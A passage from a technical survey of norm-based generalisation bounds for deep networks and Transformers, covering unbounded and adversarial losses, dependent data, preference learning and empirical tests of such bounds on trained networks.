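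The optimisation gave p = 0 for every matrix in every model. For the attention matrices, one reason is that each head works in 64 dimensions, so its query-key matrix and its combined value-output matrix have rank at most 64. The singular values of the feedforward matrices decay more slowly, but for them the higher powers of depth and width outweighed any benefit of a positive p.

This limits what the test shows about trained weights. Trained matrices usually have the full rank that their shape allows. If these do, the selected factor depends only on the architecture, so it would be the same before training or after training on random labels. A test of spectral adaptivity would need models for which an intermediate p gives the smallest bound, and Sakai and Imaizumi provide only a constructed one.

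### From the analysed block to deployed models

The multi-layer theorems concern a block that differs from the one in most deployed Transformers in several ways:

| Part | Analysed block | Typical deployed model | Consequence for the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | One | Several per layer | A factor of H^(3/2) for H heads, or 42 for 12 heads |
| Normalisation | Projection onto the unit ball | Layer normalisation or RMSNorm | A Lipschitz constant that depends on the shortest vectors |
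| Skip connections | None | Around attention and around the feedforward part | Each part's Lipschitz constant increases by 1 |
| Feedforward part | One matrix after σ | Two matrices with σ between them | Another norm in the product and another cover |
| Output | One number, read from one token | A score for every word in the vocabulary, often at every position | An extra factor that grows with the vocabulary |

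Some of these changes are routine. The factor for multiple heads comes from covering each head separately, and Trauger and Tewari need only a factor of H for a single layer with H heads. For predicting one masked word from a vocabulary of K words, they use a vector contraction inequality, which adds a factor of about √K, or about 173 for 30,000 words. Training on every next token also makes the examples overlap, which affects the sampling assumptions.

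Skip connections are easy to include in the bound, but they increase it substantially when the blocks already have large Lipschitz constants. With spectral norms of 1, attention has Lipschitz constant 5 and the feedforward part has constant 1, so a block without skips contributes a factor of 5. With a skip around each part, it contributes (1 + 5)(1 + 1) = 12. Over 12 blocks, the skips increase the product by a factor of about 37,000.

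Normalisation is the harder problem. Replacing layer normalisation with a projection changes the function, so a bound for the projected model does not apply to the original, even with the same weights. A proof for the original must bound how much layer normalisation magnifies errors in short vectors, which Sakai and Imaizumi leave to future work.

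## Changing the loss or the sampling

A new architecture changes the complexity of the function class. A new loss or kind of data can also invalidate the steps that turn this complexity into a risk bound. Those steps assume that the loss is bounded and Lipschitz in a single output, and that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Regression, language modelling and preference learning each violate at least one of these assumptions.

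### Unbounded losses

McDiarmid's inequality needs a loss with a finite range c, and the confidence term is proportional to c. Squared error, (f(x) − y)², has no finite range. Neither does cross-entropy, which for scores z_1, …, z_K and correct class y is ln Σ exp(z_k) − z_y.

One remedy is to truncate the loss, replacing ℓ with min(ℓ, c). The guarantee then covers only the truncated loss. If a model has a loss of a million on one input in 10,000, those inputs add 100 to its risk but only c/10,000 to its truncated risk.

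Truncation also gives squared error a Lipschitz constant, which it otherwise lacks. Since

(u − y)² − (v − y)² = (u − v)(u + v − 2y),

the constant is 2a as long as predictions stay within a of the label. A squared error of at most c means a = √c, so the constant is 2√c. *Distribution-dependent Generalization Bounds for Tuning Linear Regression Across Tasks* (2025) uses this implication from boundedness to Lipschitz continuity. It does not hold for every loss, as the zero-one loss shows. In their 2025 paper on low-rank networks, Ledent and colleagues give the constant for truncated squared error as 2c. This is ten times too large for c = 100, which is harmless, but ten times too small for c = 0.01, which would make the bound invalid.

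Another remedy is to bound the outputs by the norms that already appear in the complexity. No output is longer than S = B∏‖A_i‖, so cross-entropy is at most ln K + √2·S. If the labels lie between −1 and 1, squared error is at most (S + 1)², with Lipschitz constant 2(S + 1). For ten layers, B = 1, ten classes, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the two remedies give:

| Loss | Range | Lipschitz constant | Confidence term |
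|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, truncated at 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.07 |
| Squared error, spectral norms of 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.07 |
| Squared error, spectral norms of 2 | 1.05 million | 2,050 | 19,000 |
| Cross-entropy, truncated at 5 | 5 | √2 | 0.09 |
| Cross-entropy, spectral norms of 1 | 3.7 | √2 | 0.07 |
| Cross-entropy, spectral norms of 2 | 1,450 | √2 | 26 |

With spectral norms of 2, the confidence term alone makes both bounds useless. For squared error, the complexity term is also larger because the product of norms enters twice, once through the network's complexity and once through the loss's Lipschitz constant. In regression with bounded labels, clipping the network's predictions to the range of the labels avoids both problems. Clipping never increases the squared error, and because it is 1-Lipschitz, the contraction lemma ensures that it does not increase the Rademacher complexity either.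 The guarantee then holds for the clipped network, so that is the network to deploy.

If the labels are unbounded too, a proof can assume that large losses are rare. The risk splits exactly into two parts,

R(f) = E min(ℓ, c) + E max(ℓ − c, 0),

and the tail assumption has to bound the second part for every f in the class. Suppose the label is a standard Gaussian variable and the model always predicts 0. Truncating at c = 10 leaves an expected excess of 0.003, and the confidence term for n = 50,000 is 0.18. Truncating at 20 makes the excess negligible but doubles the confidence term. With light tails like these, c needs to grow only logarithmically with n.

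He and Xing start from a theorem for bounded losses and then assume Gaussian inputs and labels, for which squared error is unbounded. Applying the theorem in that setting requires an extra truncation or tail argument. *A Theory on Flow Matching with Neural Networks* (2026) proves a lemma for unbounded losses on vector outputs. It relies on the dynamics of gradient descent to control the size of the networks, so the result is specific to that training method.

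### Losses of several outputs

The scalar contraction lemma removes a loss that depends on one number. Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, extended it to networks with K outputs. If each φ_i has Lipschitz constant λ in Euclidean distance, then

E sup Σ_i ε_i φ_i(f(x_i)) ≤ √2 λ · E sup Σ_i Σ_k ε_ik f_k(x_i).

On the right-hand side, each output of each example has its own random sign. The proof follows the scalar one until the Lipschitz condition produces the length of the vector f(x_1) − g(x_1). Khintchine's inequality then bounds the length of any vector v by √2 times the average of |Σ ε_k v_k|, which introduces the additional signs.

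Maurer shows that a more convenient version of the inequality, which keeps one sign per example and has the length of Σ ε_i f(x_i) on the right, is false whatever the constant. For linear maps with bounded Frobenius norm, it would give a bound that does not depend on the number of outputs, which contradicts the lower bound of Magen and Shamir.

The right-hand side of the valid inequality is at most the sum of the complexities of the K outputs, and it equals that sum if the outputs can vary independently. For linear maps x ↦ Wx with ‖W‖_F ≤ M, it grows only with √K. In the earlier linear example, with norm limit 10, B = γ = 1 and n = 10,000, the complexity term for two classes was 0.20. The ramp loss for several classes has Lipschitz constant √2/γ. With ten classes, the term is 4.0 if each class's weight vector has norm at most 10, and 1.3 if the whole matrix has Frobenius norm at most 10.

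Maurer's inequality also extends the peeling theorem of Golowich and colleagues, which covers only scalar outputs, to networks with several outputs. Applying the theorem to each output separately and adding the results shows that the complexity of the loss class is at most 2K/γ times the scalar bound. *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2023) proves a version of the inequality that holds inside any convex increasing function, including the exponential that Golowich and colleagues use. This version could be a starting point for a better dependence on K.

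Many losses change little when every output changes a little. For example, cross-entropy and the margin are both 2-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, so they change by at most twice the largest change in any single output, however many classes there are. Foster and Rakhlin (2019), in *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity*, use this property to reduce the factor K to √K. They cover each output separately, to within η on every example. Combining the K covers multiplies the logarithm of the covering number by K, and the complexity depends on the square root of that logarithm, which gives the factor √K.

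Foster and Rakhlin's theorem contains an unspecified constant and a logarithm raised to a power slightly above 3/2. For linear predictors and n = 10,000, this logarithmic factor is about 10, so even if the constant is 1, the bound improves on Maurer's only beyond roughly 100 classes. The theorem also requires each output's complexity on the worst possible sample, so it cannot use the actual lengths of the training inputs. They prove that this requirement is unavoidable with an example where each input lies on one of K axes and output k responds only to axis k. Only n/K of the inputs affect each output, so each output has low complexity on the sample, but the maximum of the outputs combines all of them, and the factor is again of order K.

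*On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning* (2025) uses the Euclidean version throughout and notes that losses with a better Lipschitz property could use the other inequalities. It is therefore worth computing a new loss's Lipschitz constant in both norms before choosing one.

### Adversarial losses

An adversarial loss is the largest loss an attacker can cause by changing the input slightly, max ℓ(f(x′), y) over all x′ within distance r of x. It has the same range as the original loss and depends on one example at a time, so the general risk bound still holds, but the complexity term is difficult to bound.

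For linear classifiers, the maximum has a simple form. An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to r lowers the margin y(w·x) by exactly r‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If ‖w‖ ≤ M and the inputs have d coordinates, then ‖w‖₁ can be as large as M√d, and the complexity is at most

MB/√n + rM√d/(2√n).

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, prove matching upper and lower bounds on adversarial Rademacher complexity. It is never smaller than the ordinary complexity, and it grows with a power of the dimension unless ‖w‖₁ is bounded.

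The dimension factor adds relatively little to the bound for images, because B contains it too. For CIFAR-10 images and a standard attack size of r = 8/255, the second term is 0.87M/√n. If the root mean square pixel value is 0.5, the first term is 27.7M/√n, so the attack adds about 3% to this upper bound.

For neural networks, Yin and colleagues prove that the dimension dependence remains. They obtain an upper bound only for networks with one hidden layer, using a surrogate loss that is easier to analyse and never smaller than the adversarial loss. A small surrogate risk therefore guarantees a small adversarial risk, but the bound also uses the surrogate training error, which can be much larger than the error under real attacks. For their one-layer Transformer, He and Xing also use a surrogate loss.

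Peeling fails for deeper networks because it treats the inputs as fixed. The worst perturbation for an L-layer network generally differs from the worst one for its first L − 1 layers, so removing a layer changes the inputs. The covering proof has a similar problem, since two nearby networks can have different worst inputs.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, solve the second problem with a short argument. Let x_f and x_g be the worst inputs for networks f and g, and suppose f has the larger adversarial loss. Since x_g is the worst input for g, the loss of g at x_f is no larger than at x_g. Hence

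loss of f at x_f − loss of g at x_g ≤ loss of f at x_f − loss of g at x_f.

The right-hand side compares both networks on the same input. That input depends on both networks, however, so the cover has to work for every input within reach of the attacker. Xiao and colleagues therefore cover the weights instead of the layers' outputs, which makes the number of parameters a factor in the bound. For attacks measured in Euclidean distance and Frobenius norms of at most M_i, the complexity is of order

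(B + r) · h√(L ln L) · M_1 ⋯ M_L / √n.

They also prove a lower bound of order (B + r) M_1 ⋯ M_L/√n, so the factor h√(L ln L) may not be necessary. They say their upper bound depends on depth and width in a way comparable to the covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues. But the covering bound multiplies spectral norms, whose product can be far smaller than the product of Frobenius norms.

For the ramp loss, the same cover should give a much smaller bound. Two ramp losses differ by at most 1, so Dudley's integral can stop at radius 1/2 instead of running up to the largest possible output. The product of norms then appears only inside a logarithm, as in Long and Sedghi's bound for convolutional networks. For ten layers of width 1,000, with n = 50,000 and a norm product of 10¹² after division by the margin, the published multi-class bound is about 10¹⁵. The modified bound is about 80 before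 constants, which is still vacuous.

Xiao and colleagues also trained 88 models of the VGG family, a standard type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Adversarial training, which fits the network to attacked images, consistently produced a larger product of Frobenius norms, relative to the margin, than ordinary training. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the errors in per cent were:

| Training | Errors measured on | Training error | Test error | Gap |
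|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean images | 0 | 10.45 | 10.45 |
| Ordinary | Attacked images | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Adversarial | Clean images | 0 | 26.34 | 26.34 |
| Adversarial | Attacked images | 0.02 | 58.92 | 58.90 |

They attribute the increase from 10.45 to 26.34 to the larger weights. That is plausible, but adversarial training also changes the training images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the norms. Increasing weight decay reduced both the norms and the gap, but it also made the training data harder to fit.

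They attribute the further increase to 58.90 to the adversarial bound having larger constants than the ordinary one. This explanation is less convincing, because the attack itself changes B + r by only about 3% when pixel values go up to 1. Most of the difference between the two constants comes from the factor h, which the covering proof introduces and which does not depend on the attack.

### Losses on pairs and tuples

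Ranking and similarity learning use losses on pairs of examples. A sample of n examples gives n(n − 1) ordered pairs, but each example appears in 2(n − 1) of them, so the pairs are not independent and symmetrisation does not apply.

The standard solution, decoupling, is to shuffle the examples and split them into ⌊n/2⌋ disjoint pairs. The losses on these pairs are independent, and averaging over all shuffles gives back the average over all pairs. The supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema, so the expected largest gap over all pairs is at most the expected largest gap for ⌊n/2⌋ independent pairs. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* proves this inequality for any convex increasing function of the supremum, which also covers the confidence term.

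With 10,000 examples there are almost 100 million pairs, but the bound is the same as for 5,000 independent pairs. At δ = 0.05 and for a loss between 0 and 1, the term √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) is 0.017 for m = 5,000. Treating all the pairs as independent would give 0.00012. *Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning with Neural Mean Embeddings* (2026) uses the same effective sample size, with a Rademacher complexity that averages over random pairings.

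Contrastive learning uses larger groups. It trains a representation f so that an anchor x is closer to a positive example x⁺ from the same class than to k negative examples from other classes. A typical loss is

ln(1 + Σ exp(−v_i)), with v_i = f(x)·f(x⁺) − f(x)·f(x_i⁻).

This loss is 1-Lipschitz in the largest change of any v_i, so the bound need not grow much with the number of negatives, k. *Generalization Analysis for Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning under Non-IID Settings* (Hieu and Ledent, 2025) reports that the first bounds grew with √k and that later work reduced the dependence to logarithmic. But those bounds assume independent tuples, while in practice people assemble many tuples from one pool of labelled examples.

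Hieu and Ledent split the error into two parts. The first is the difference between the M tuples used in training and all the tuples the pool allows. Given the pool, the training tuples are independent draws, so this part shrinks as 1/√M. The second is the difference between all possible tuples and the population, which they bound by decoupling, one class at a time. This part depends on the number of disjoint tuples in the pool. In a pool of 50,000 examples with ten equal classes, one class provides 2,500 disjoint anchor–positive pairs, and the other classes provide 45,000/k disjoint groups of k negatives. With k = 100, that allows only 450 disjoint tuples. Sampling a million tuples reduces 1/√M to 0.001, but the second part stays at about 1/√450 = 0.047, before accounting for constants and the complexity of the function class.

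### Dependent data

The tokens in a document depend on one another, so a corpus of 10,000 documents with 1,000 tokens each does not provide ten million independent examples. If the documents are independent, one can treat the average loss over each document as the loss of one example and apply the theorems with n = 10,000. For a loss between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the confidence term is then 0.04, compared with 0.0013 if n were the number of tokens. He and Xing similarly count each prompt as one example.

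Counting tokens as samples requires a further argument. Under a mixing condition, tokens far apart in the sequence are nearly independent. The usual proof cuts the sequence into blocks and uses every second one, which leaves gaps between the blocks it uses. With blocks of 100 tokens, ten million tokens give 50,000 usable blocks. The failure probability rises by 50,000 times the remaining dependence across a gap, so that dependence must be below one in a million to keep the increase under 0.05. Text within a document is unlikely to meet this requirement, because the topic and the author stay the same.

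A martingale argument allows arbitrary dependence among tokens, but its guarantee applies to predictions in the contexts that actually occurred, not to the risk on new documents. It compares the loss on each token with its expected value given all the earlier tokens. For a model fixed in advance, the average difference is small by Azuma's inequality. Extending the result to a whole class of models also requires a sequential version of Rademacher complexity, in which each input may depend on earlier random signs. Network bounds for fixed inputs do not automatically carry over to this version, but covers of the weights that are accurate for every input of bounded length, such as Trauger and Tewari's, do.

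### Distribution shift

The population risk in all these theorems is the expected loss under the distribution that produced the training data. For a loss between 0 and 1, moving to another distribution can raise the risk by up to the total variation distance between the two, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any single event. More training data from the original distribution does not reduce this distance.

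If one knows how many times more likely each example is under the new distribution than under the training distribution, one can weight its training loss by that ratio. Weights of up to 20 multiply both the range of the loss and the confidence term by 20. Weighting cannot help with inputs that never occur under the training distribution.

### A reuse in preference learning

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies norm bounds to training language models on preferences. Each example has a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. Human labels are expensive, so the framework combines n human-labelled comparisons with a larger number, N, labelled by another model, whose labels may be biased. It trains on the AI labels and subtracts an estimate of their bias, obtained by comparing AI and human labels on the human-labelled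 examples. Because the responses in the two sets come from different models, it also weights the human-labelled examples by a density ratio.

The first theorem compares the trained policy, meaning the model's distribution over responses, with the best one in the class. The shortfall in reward is of order

(1/(βε)) · [ (v/N)^(1/4) + (vν/n)^(1/4) + √ν · (error in the weights) ].

Here β is the strength of the penalty for departing from a reference policy, ε is a lower limit on the reference policy's probability for any response, and ν is the rate at which AI and human labels disagree. The index v measures the complexity of the policy class. To show that v can be finite for neural networks, Xia and colleagues import the covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues for feedforward networks and the single-head bound of Edelman and colleagues for Transformers. They state the conditions explicitly:

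| Condition of the standard derivation | How the framework meets it | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Finite range | Bounded scores and rewards | A limit on the network's outputs |
| Lipschitz loss | The logistic loss has slope at most 1 | Nothing further |
| Several outputs | One cover for the scores of all responses | A finite list of possible responses |
| Independent examples | An assumption for each source | A fresh, independent draw for every comparison |
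| One distribution | Weights for the two response sources | The same prompt distribution in both, and overlapping responses |

The independence condition excludes common ways of collecting preferences. Ranking four responses to each of 10,000 prompts produces 60,000 comparisons, but the six comparisons for each prompt share responses, so n is 10,000. An annotator's judgments on different prompts may also be dependent. Xia and colleagues leave dependent human comparisons to future work. Their experiments do not test this condition on human annotators, because the labels come from a language model for summarisation and dialogue and from a reward model for sentiment.

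The weights correct for different responses but not for different prompts. The paper suggests that human comparisons could come from an external dataset, but its theory then requires that dataset's prompts to follow the same distribution as the AI-labelled ones. Weights on long texts can also become extreme. If one model gives each token a probability 10% higher than the other, the weight for two 100-token responses is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. The theorem allows unbounded weights if a moment of order above two is finite, so its proof cannot use McDiarmid's inequality directly. It gives an order of magnitude in probability, without explicit constants or a confidence parameter δ.

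The condition on ε is the most restrictive for free text. The probabilities of all responses sum to 1, so ε is at most one divided by the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 30,000 and responses of 100 tokens, 1/ε is at least 10⁴⁴⁷, so the theorem is informative only when responses are chosen from a short list. The imported networks also score complete responses from such a list, whereas a language model generates text token by token.

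The imported bound is too large to be useful, even for a short list. For a feedforward network with ten layers of width 1,000, spectral norms of 1, zero as the reference and inputs of length 1, the smallest possible correction factor is 10^(3/2), which makes v about two million before constants. With N = 50,000, n = 5,000, β = 0.1 and ten possible responses, the first term of the bound is at least 250. The network's scores lie between −1 and 1, so under the paper's assumptions the rewards of any two responses to a prompt differ by at most 0.2.

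## What happens when the bounds are computed on trained networks

On trained networks, one can check whether the bound is below 1 (non-vacuous), whether it is larger for networks that generalise worse, and whether it falls with n as fast as the test error does. A bound can pass one check and fail another. For example, a bound that always equals 10,000 times the true gap ranks networks perfectly even though it is vacuous. If a bound equals 0.5 for every network, it is non-vacuous but useless for comparing them.

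### The AlexNet experiments

Bartlett and colleagues mainly tested how well their bound ranks learning problems. They trained AlexNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with true and with random labels, using plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at step size 0.01. They turned off weight decay, batch normalisation and all other regularisation, and used the same settings for every dataset.

During training, the product of the spectral norms closely tracked the excess risk, which is the test error minus the training error, while the Euclidean norm of all the weights did not. The product kept growing after the excess risk levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth.

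They then compared whole distributions of margins, dividing each training example's margin by R_A‖X‖_F/n, where R_A is the spectral complexity. If γ is set to the margin of an example whose normalised margin is m, the complexity term is 1/m, up to constants and logarithms, so larger normalised margins give a smaller bound. On CIFAR-10, the margins for true and random labels looked similar before normalisation, but those for random labels were clearly smaller afterwards. MNIST had much larger normalised margins than CIFAR-10, and with random labels both datasets had small ones. Parameter counts cannot distinguish these cases, because the architecture is the same in each.

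The result for CIFAR-100, which has similar images in 100 classes, is less convincing because its normalised margins were about as small as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues consider this consistent with the high test error on CIFAR-100. But nothing can be learned from random labels, so the bound barely distinguishes a difficult task from one that can't be learned at all.

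The published figures use the entry-wise 1-norm from the first preprint, not the (2,1) norm in the final theorem. Bartlett and colleagues repeated the experiments with the (2,1) and Frobenius norms and found negligible differences. This suggests that the separation comes mostly from the spectral norms and the margins rather than the correction factor.

### How large the numbers are

The AlexNet plots leave out constants and logarithms, so they do not show whether the bound is below 1. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) trains a network with five layers of width 1,024 on MNIST. If such a network fits nearly all of 60,000 training images with margin γ, the covering bound is at least 195 whatever its weights, with zero as the reference and the original constant of 72. Without constants and logarithms, the same minimum is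 0.03.

*Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018) observed that the margin and PAC-Bayes bounds of the time did not improve on naive parameter counting. The paper's own bound was orders of magnitude smaller in practice, but it applies to a compressed version of the network. Nagarajan and Kolter describe extending such bounds to the original network as highly non-trivial.

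Ledent and colleagues also drop constants and logarithms in their numerical comparisons, so the comparisons show how the bounds change with width but not their actual size. On MNIST, they trained networks with three nonlinear hidden layers of width 300 to 700. The accuracy and the generalisation gap stayed about the same across widths, so an ideal bound would too. Their rank-based bounds grew with width, but more slowly than the competing ones. They had encouraged low rank by placing four linear layers before each nonlinear one and by using the strongest weight decay that kept accuracy above 90%. The experiment therefore shows that the bounds can benefit from low rank, but not how often ordinary training produces it.

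The CIFAR-10 networks had three convolutional and five fully connected layers, with every spectral norm constrained to 1. With moderate Schatten indices, the bounds grew linearly up to width 300, stayed roughly flat up to 700 and rose again from 800. The parameter-counting bound grew linearly throughout. Each width had only one trained network, so the final rise may be noise. Optimising the index for each layer generally gave p = 0 for the convolutional layers and moderate values for the fully connected ones, but in the BERT Miniatures comparison every index was zero.

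### Ranking many networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, evaluated over 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks they had trained. They varied one hyperparameter at a time and checked whether each measure ordered the networks by their generalisation gap. PAC-Bayes measures and some sharpness measures, which record how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly, did well. Many norm-based measures did poorly, and some correlated negatively with the gap.

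An average correlation can hide cases where a measure fails completely, so Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, looked separately at each pair of settings that differ in one hyperparameter. Every measure they tested had at least one change of setting for which it always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalization.

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, extended these tests to corrupted and perturbed CIFAR-10 images, a distribution shift that the theorems do not cover. For three convolutional architectures, they used each measure to pick one network from a set of candidates, aiming for the smallest difference between training accuracy and accuracy on the altered images. A normalised regret of 0 means that the measure picked the best candidate, and 1 that it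 picked the worst:

| Basis for the choice | Normalised regret | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.132 | 0.084 to 0.188 |
| Size of the gradient with respect to the input | 0.135 | 0.088 to 0.189 |
| Accuracy on held-out clean images | 0.178 | 0.111 to 0.255 |
| Training cross-entropy | 0.195 | 0.122 to 0.275 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360 to 0.426 |
| Loss on held-out clean images | 0.435 | 0.302 to 0.573 |

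Norm and margin measures gave mixed results. Even the best sharpness measure was not clearly better than held-out accuracy, because their intervals overlap. Many measures performed close to chance when the candidates differed only in learning rate. The ranking in the table is also exploratory, because it includes only networks with a training cross-entropy of at most 0.01, and Nakai and colleagues had not fixed that threshold in advance.

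### Changing the optimiser

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures are fragile, meaning that they react strongly to changes in training that barely affect the test error. They trained ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers, on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing. They increased the training set from 100 to 50,000 images and tracked the path norm:

| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm with few images | Change as n grows |
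|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | about 10⁵ | falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | about 10⁻¹ | no consistent direction |
| Adam | 0.001 | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | falls by four orders of magnitude |

Dividing by the margin did not remove these differences. The path norm kept changing after the network had fitted all its training examples. With SGD it drifted slowly downwards, while with Adam at the same learning rate it kept rising. In another experiment, a growing share of the training labels was replaced with wrong ones, and a tenfold change in Adam's learning rate reversed the trend of the path norm.

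Some of this fragility may come from batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 uses. The weights before a normalised layer can be rescaled without changing the function, so the norms of unmerged weights mean little. Zhang and Louis prove that, in scale-invariant networks, a training run with a fixed learning rate and weight decay has a matching run with an exponentially increasing learning rate. The two runs compute the same predictor at every step, but their weights can differ in size by orders of magnitude. Merging the normalisation into the weights would remove this source of variation, though not necessarily the others.

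A PAC-Bayes measure with its prior centred at the origin was much less sensitive to the optimiser, but its values were nearly identical on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, where the test errors differ widely. Zhang and Louis had more success with a bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training set, which was non-vacuous and ordered the three datasets correctly. Because this bound does not use the trained weights, it cannot reflect how the choice of optimiser affects generalisation.

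### More data, larger bounds

Nagarajan and Kolter trained their five-layer MNIST network on samples of different sizes, using SGD with one example per step. They stopped each run once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, so that γ = 10 was suitable for every run. These are the approximate growth rates they found, with parameter counting added for comparison:

| Quantity | Growth with n | Effect of ten times more data |
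|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^(−0.43) | divided by 2.7 |
| Distance from the initial weights | n^0.4 | multiplied by 2.5 |
| Product of spectral norms | n | multiplied by 10 |
| Covering and PAC-Bayes bounds | n^0.68 | multiplied by 4.8 |
| Parameter-counting bound | n^(−0.5) | divided by 3.2 |

The exponents are consistent with one another. If the product of five spectral norms grows like n, a typical norm grows like n^0.2. The ratio of the distance from initialisation to the spectral norm then also grows like n^0.2. Multiplying this ratio by the product of the norms and dividing by √n gives n^0.7, close to the measured rate. The norm-based bounds therefore get worse with more data, while the parameter-counting bound has roughly the right trend.

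Using other fixed reference matrices would not solve the problem. When Nagarajan and Kolter trained two networks from the same initial weights on independent samples, the distance between the two also grew with n, so no fixed reference can stay close to the trained weights for all samples. A larger γ did not remove the growth either. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the exponent 0.68 is specific to this way of training.

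Norms can still be more informative than parameter counts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, calculate the relation between norm and test error for linear regression and for random-feature models, in which training changes only the last layer. As the number of parameters increases, the test error of such models can peak near n parameters and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. When the error is plotted against the norm of the solution instead, the second descent disappears, and for models with more than n parameters the error rises with the norm. But the norm alone does not determine the error even in these simple models, because a smaller and a larger model can have the same norm, and the larger one then has the lower error.

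### A problem where uniform convergence fails

All the bounds in the earlier sections rely on uniform convergence, meaning they bound the generalization gap for every function in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter construct a problem where this approach cannot give a useful bound for any choice of class.

Each input has two parts, a signal s and noise z. The signal is 2yu, where y = ±1 is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise has D independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 to increase y(w·x) on each of the n training examples. Its weights are then 2nu for the signal and Σ y_i z_i for the noise.

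Take D = 1,000n. The margins come out as follows:

- **New examples:** The signal contributes 4. The new noise is nearly orthogonal to the old noise, so it adds only a random term with standard deviation of about 1. The error rate is below 0.01%.
- **Training examples:** The weights contain each example's own noise vector, which adds about 32. The margin is about 36, and the training error is zero.
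- **Training examples with the sign of z reversed:** The noise now contributes about −32, so the margin is about −28. The classifier gets every one of these examples wrong.

A sample with reversed noise has the same distribution as an ordinary one. If a fixed class contains the learned classifier for at least 95% of samples, then for at least 95% of samples S it also contains the classifier learned from the reversed version of S. This classifier has 100% error on S and a risk close to zero. The largest value of R̂ − R in the class therefore has a mean of about 0.95 or more. Symmetrisation bounds this mean by 2 Rad_n(G), just as it does for R − R̂, so the Rademacher bound is nearly vacuous.

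This holds even if every classifier in the class has a tiny test error. The usual norm bound is no better, because the weight vector has length about 6√n, which makes the complexity term about 1.9 for every n.

The problematic classifiers do worse on S than on new data, so they would not affect a bound on R − R̂ alone. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that such a one-sided bound could avoid their result. But they point out that existing techniques bound the difference in both directions, and they show that PAC-Bayes bounds have the same problem.

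Nagarajan and Kolter also demonstrate the effect in a trained ReLU network with one hidden layer of width 100,000. The two classes lie on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The test error falls like 1/√n as the number of training points n grows from about 4,000 to 65,000. They then move each training point to the other sphere and flip its label. The resulting sample has the original distribution, but the network misclassifies all of it. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple overall but has small distortions around the training points.

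The result does not apply to training with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. It also does not contradict the classical theorem that a class is learnable only if uniform convergence holds for it. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability and still fail to explain how a particular algorithm performs on a particular distribution.

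### Two replies

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a substitute for the learned predictor. For a learned predictor f and a substitute g, the gap splits into three parts:

R(f) − R̂(f) = [R(f) − R(g)] + [R(g) − R̂(g)] + [R̂(g) − R̂(f)].

Uniform convergence is needed only to bound the middle part. In the linear example, g could be the classifier without its noise weights. This g makes no errors and belongs to a class with few parameters, so the last two parts are easy to control. The first part is the extra error that the noise weights cause on new examples, which is below 0.01% by the calculation above. For a similar example, Negrea and colleagues construct their substitute by retraining on partly redrawn data.

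They also treat linear regression with more coordinates than examples and noisy labels. The smallest-norm solution fits the noise exactly, yet under suitable conditions its risk approaches the noise variance, the lowest possible risk. If a class contains this solution for more than two thirds of samples, its uniform gap cannot settle at or below 1.5 times the noise variance. Their substitute is the smallest-norm solution for the same data without label noise. After a reader found an error, they corrected the theorem by assuming the same conditions on the data as earlier work.

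This approach gives uniform convergence a role again, but the first part of the gap needs a separate argument for each problem. In a deep network, we aren't given the split between signal and noise that made the linear example easy.

The second reply restricts uniform convergence to predictors that fit the actual sample. This excludes the classifiers that cause the problem above, because their error on S is 100%. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) studies a linear problem where a uniform bound over all predictors of limited norm cannot show any learning. Restricting the bound to predictors with zero training error is enough to prove that the smallest-norm solution has risk approaching the lowest possible value as n grows.

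Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extend this to general linear regression with Gaussian inputs. With high probability, every w of length at most M that fits the training data exactly has a squared-error risk of at most

(1 + a small term) · M² E‖x‖²/n.

This is essentially the square of the Rademacher bound MB/√n for linear predictors. A few dominant input directions can be treated separately, so that E‖x‖² is replaced by the total variance τ of the others. The smallest-norm solution has length of at most about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/τ), where w* contains the true weights and σ² is the noise variance. Inserting this for M gives a risk of about

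(σ + ‖w*‖√(τ/n))².

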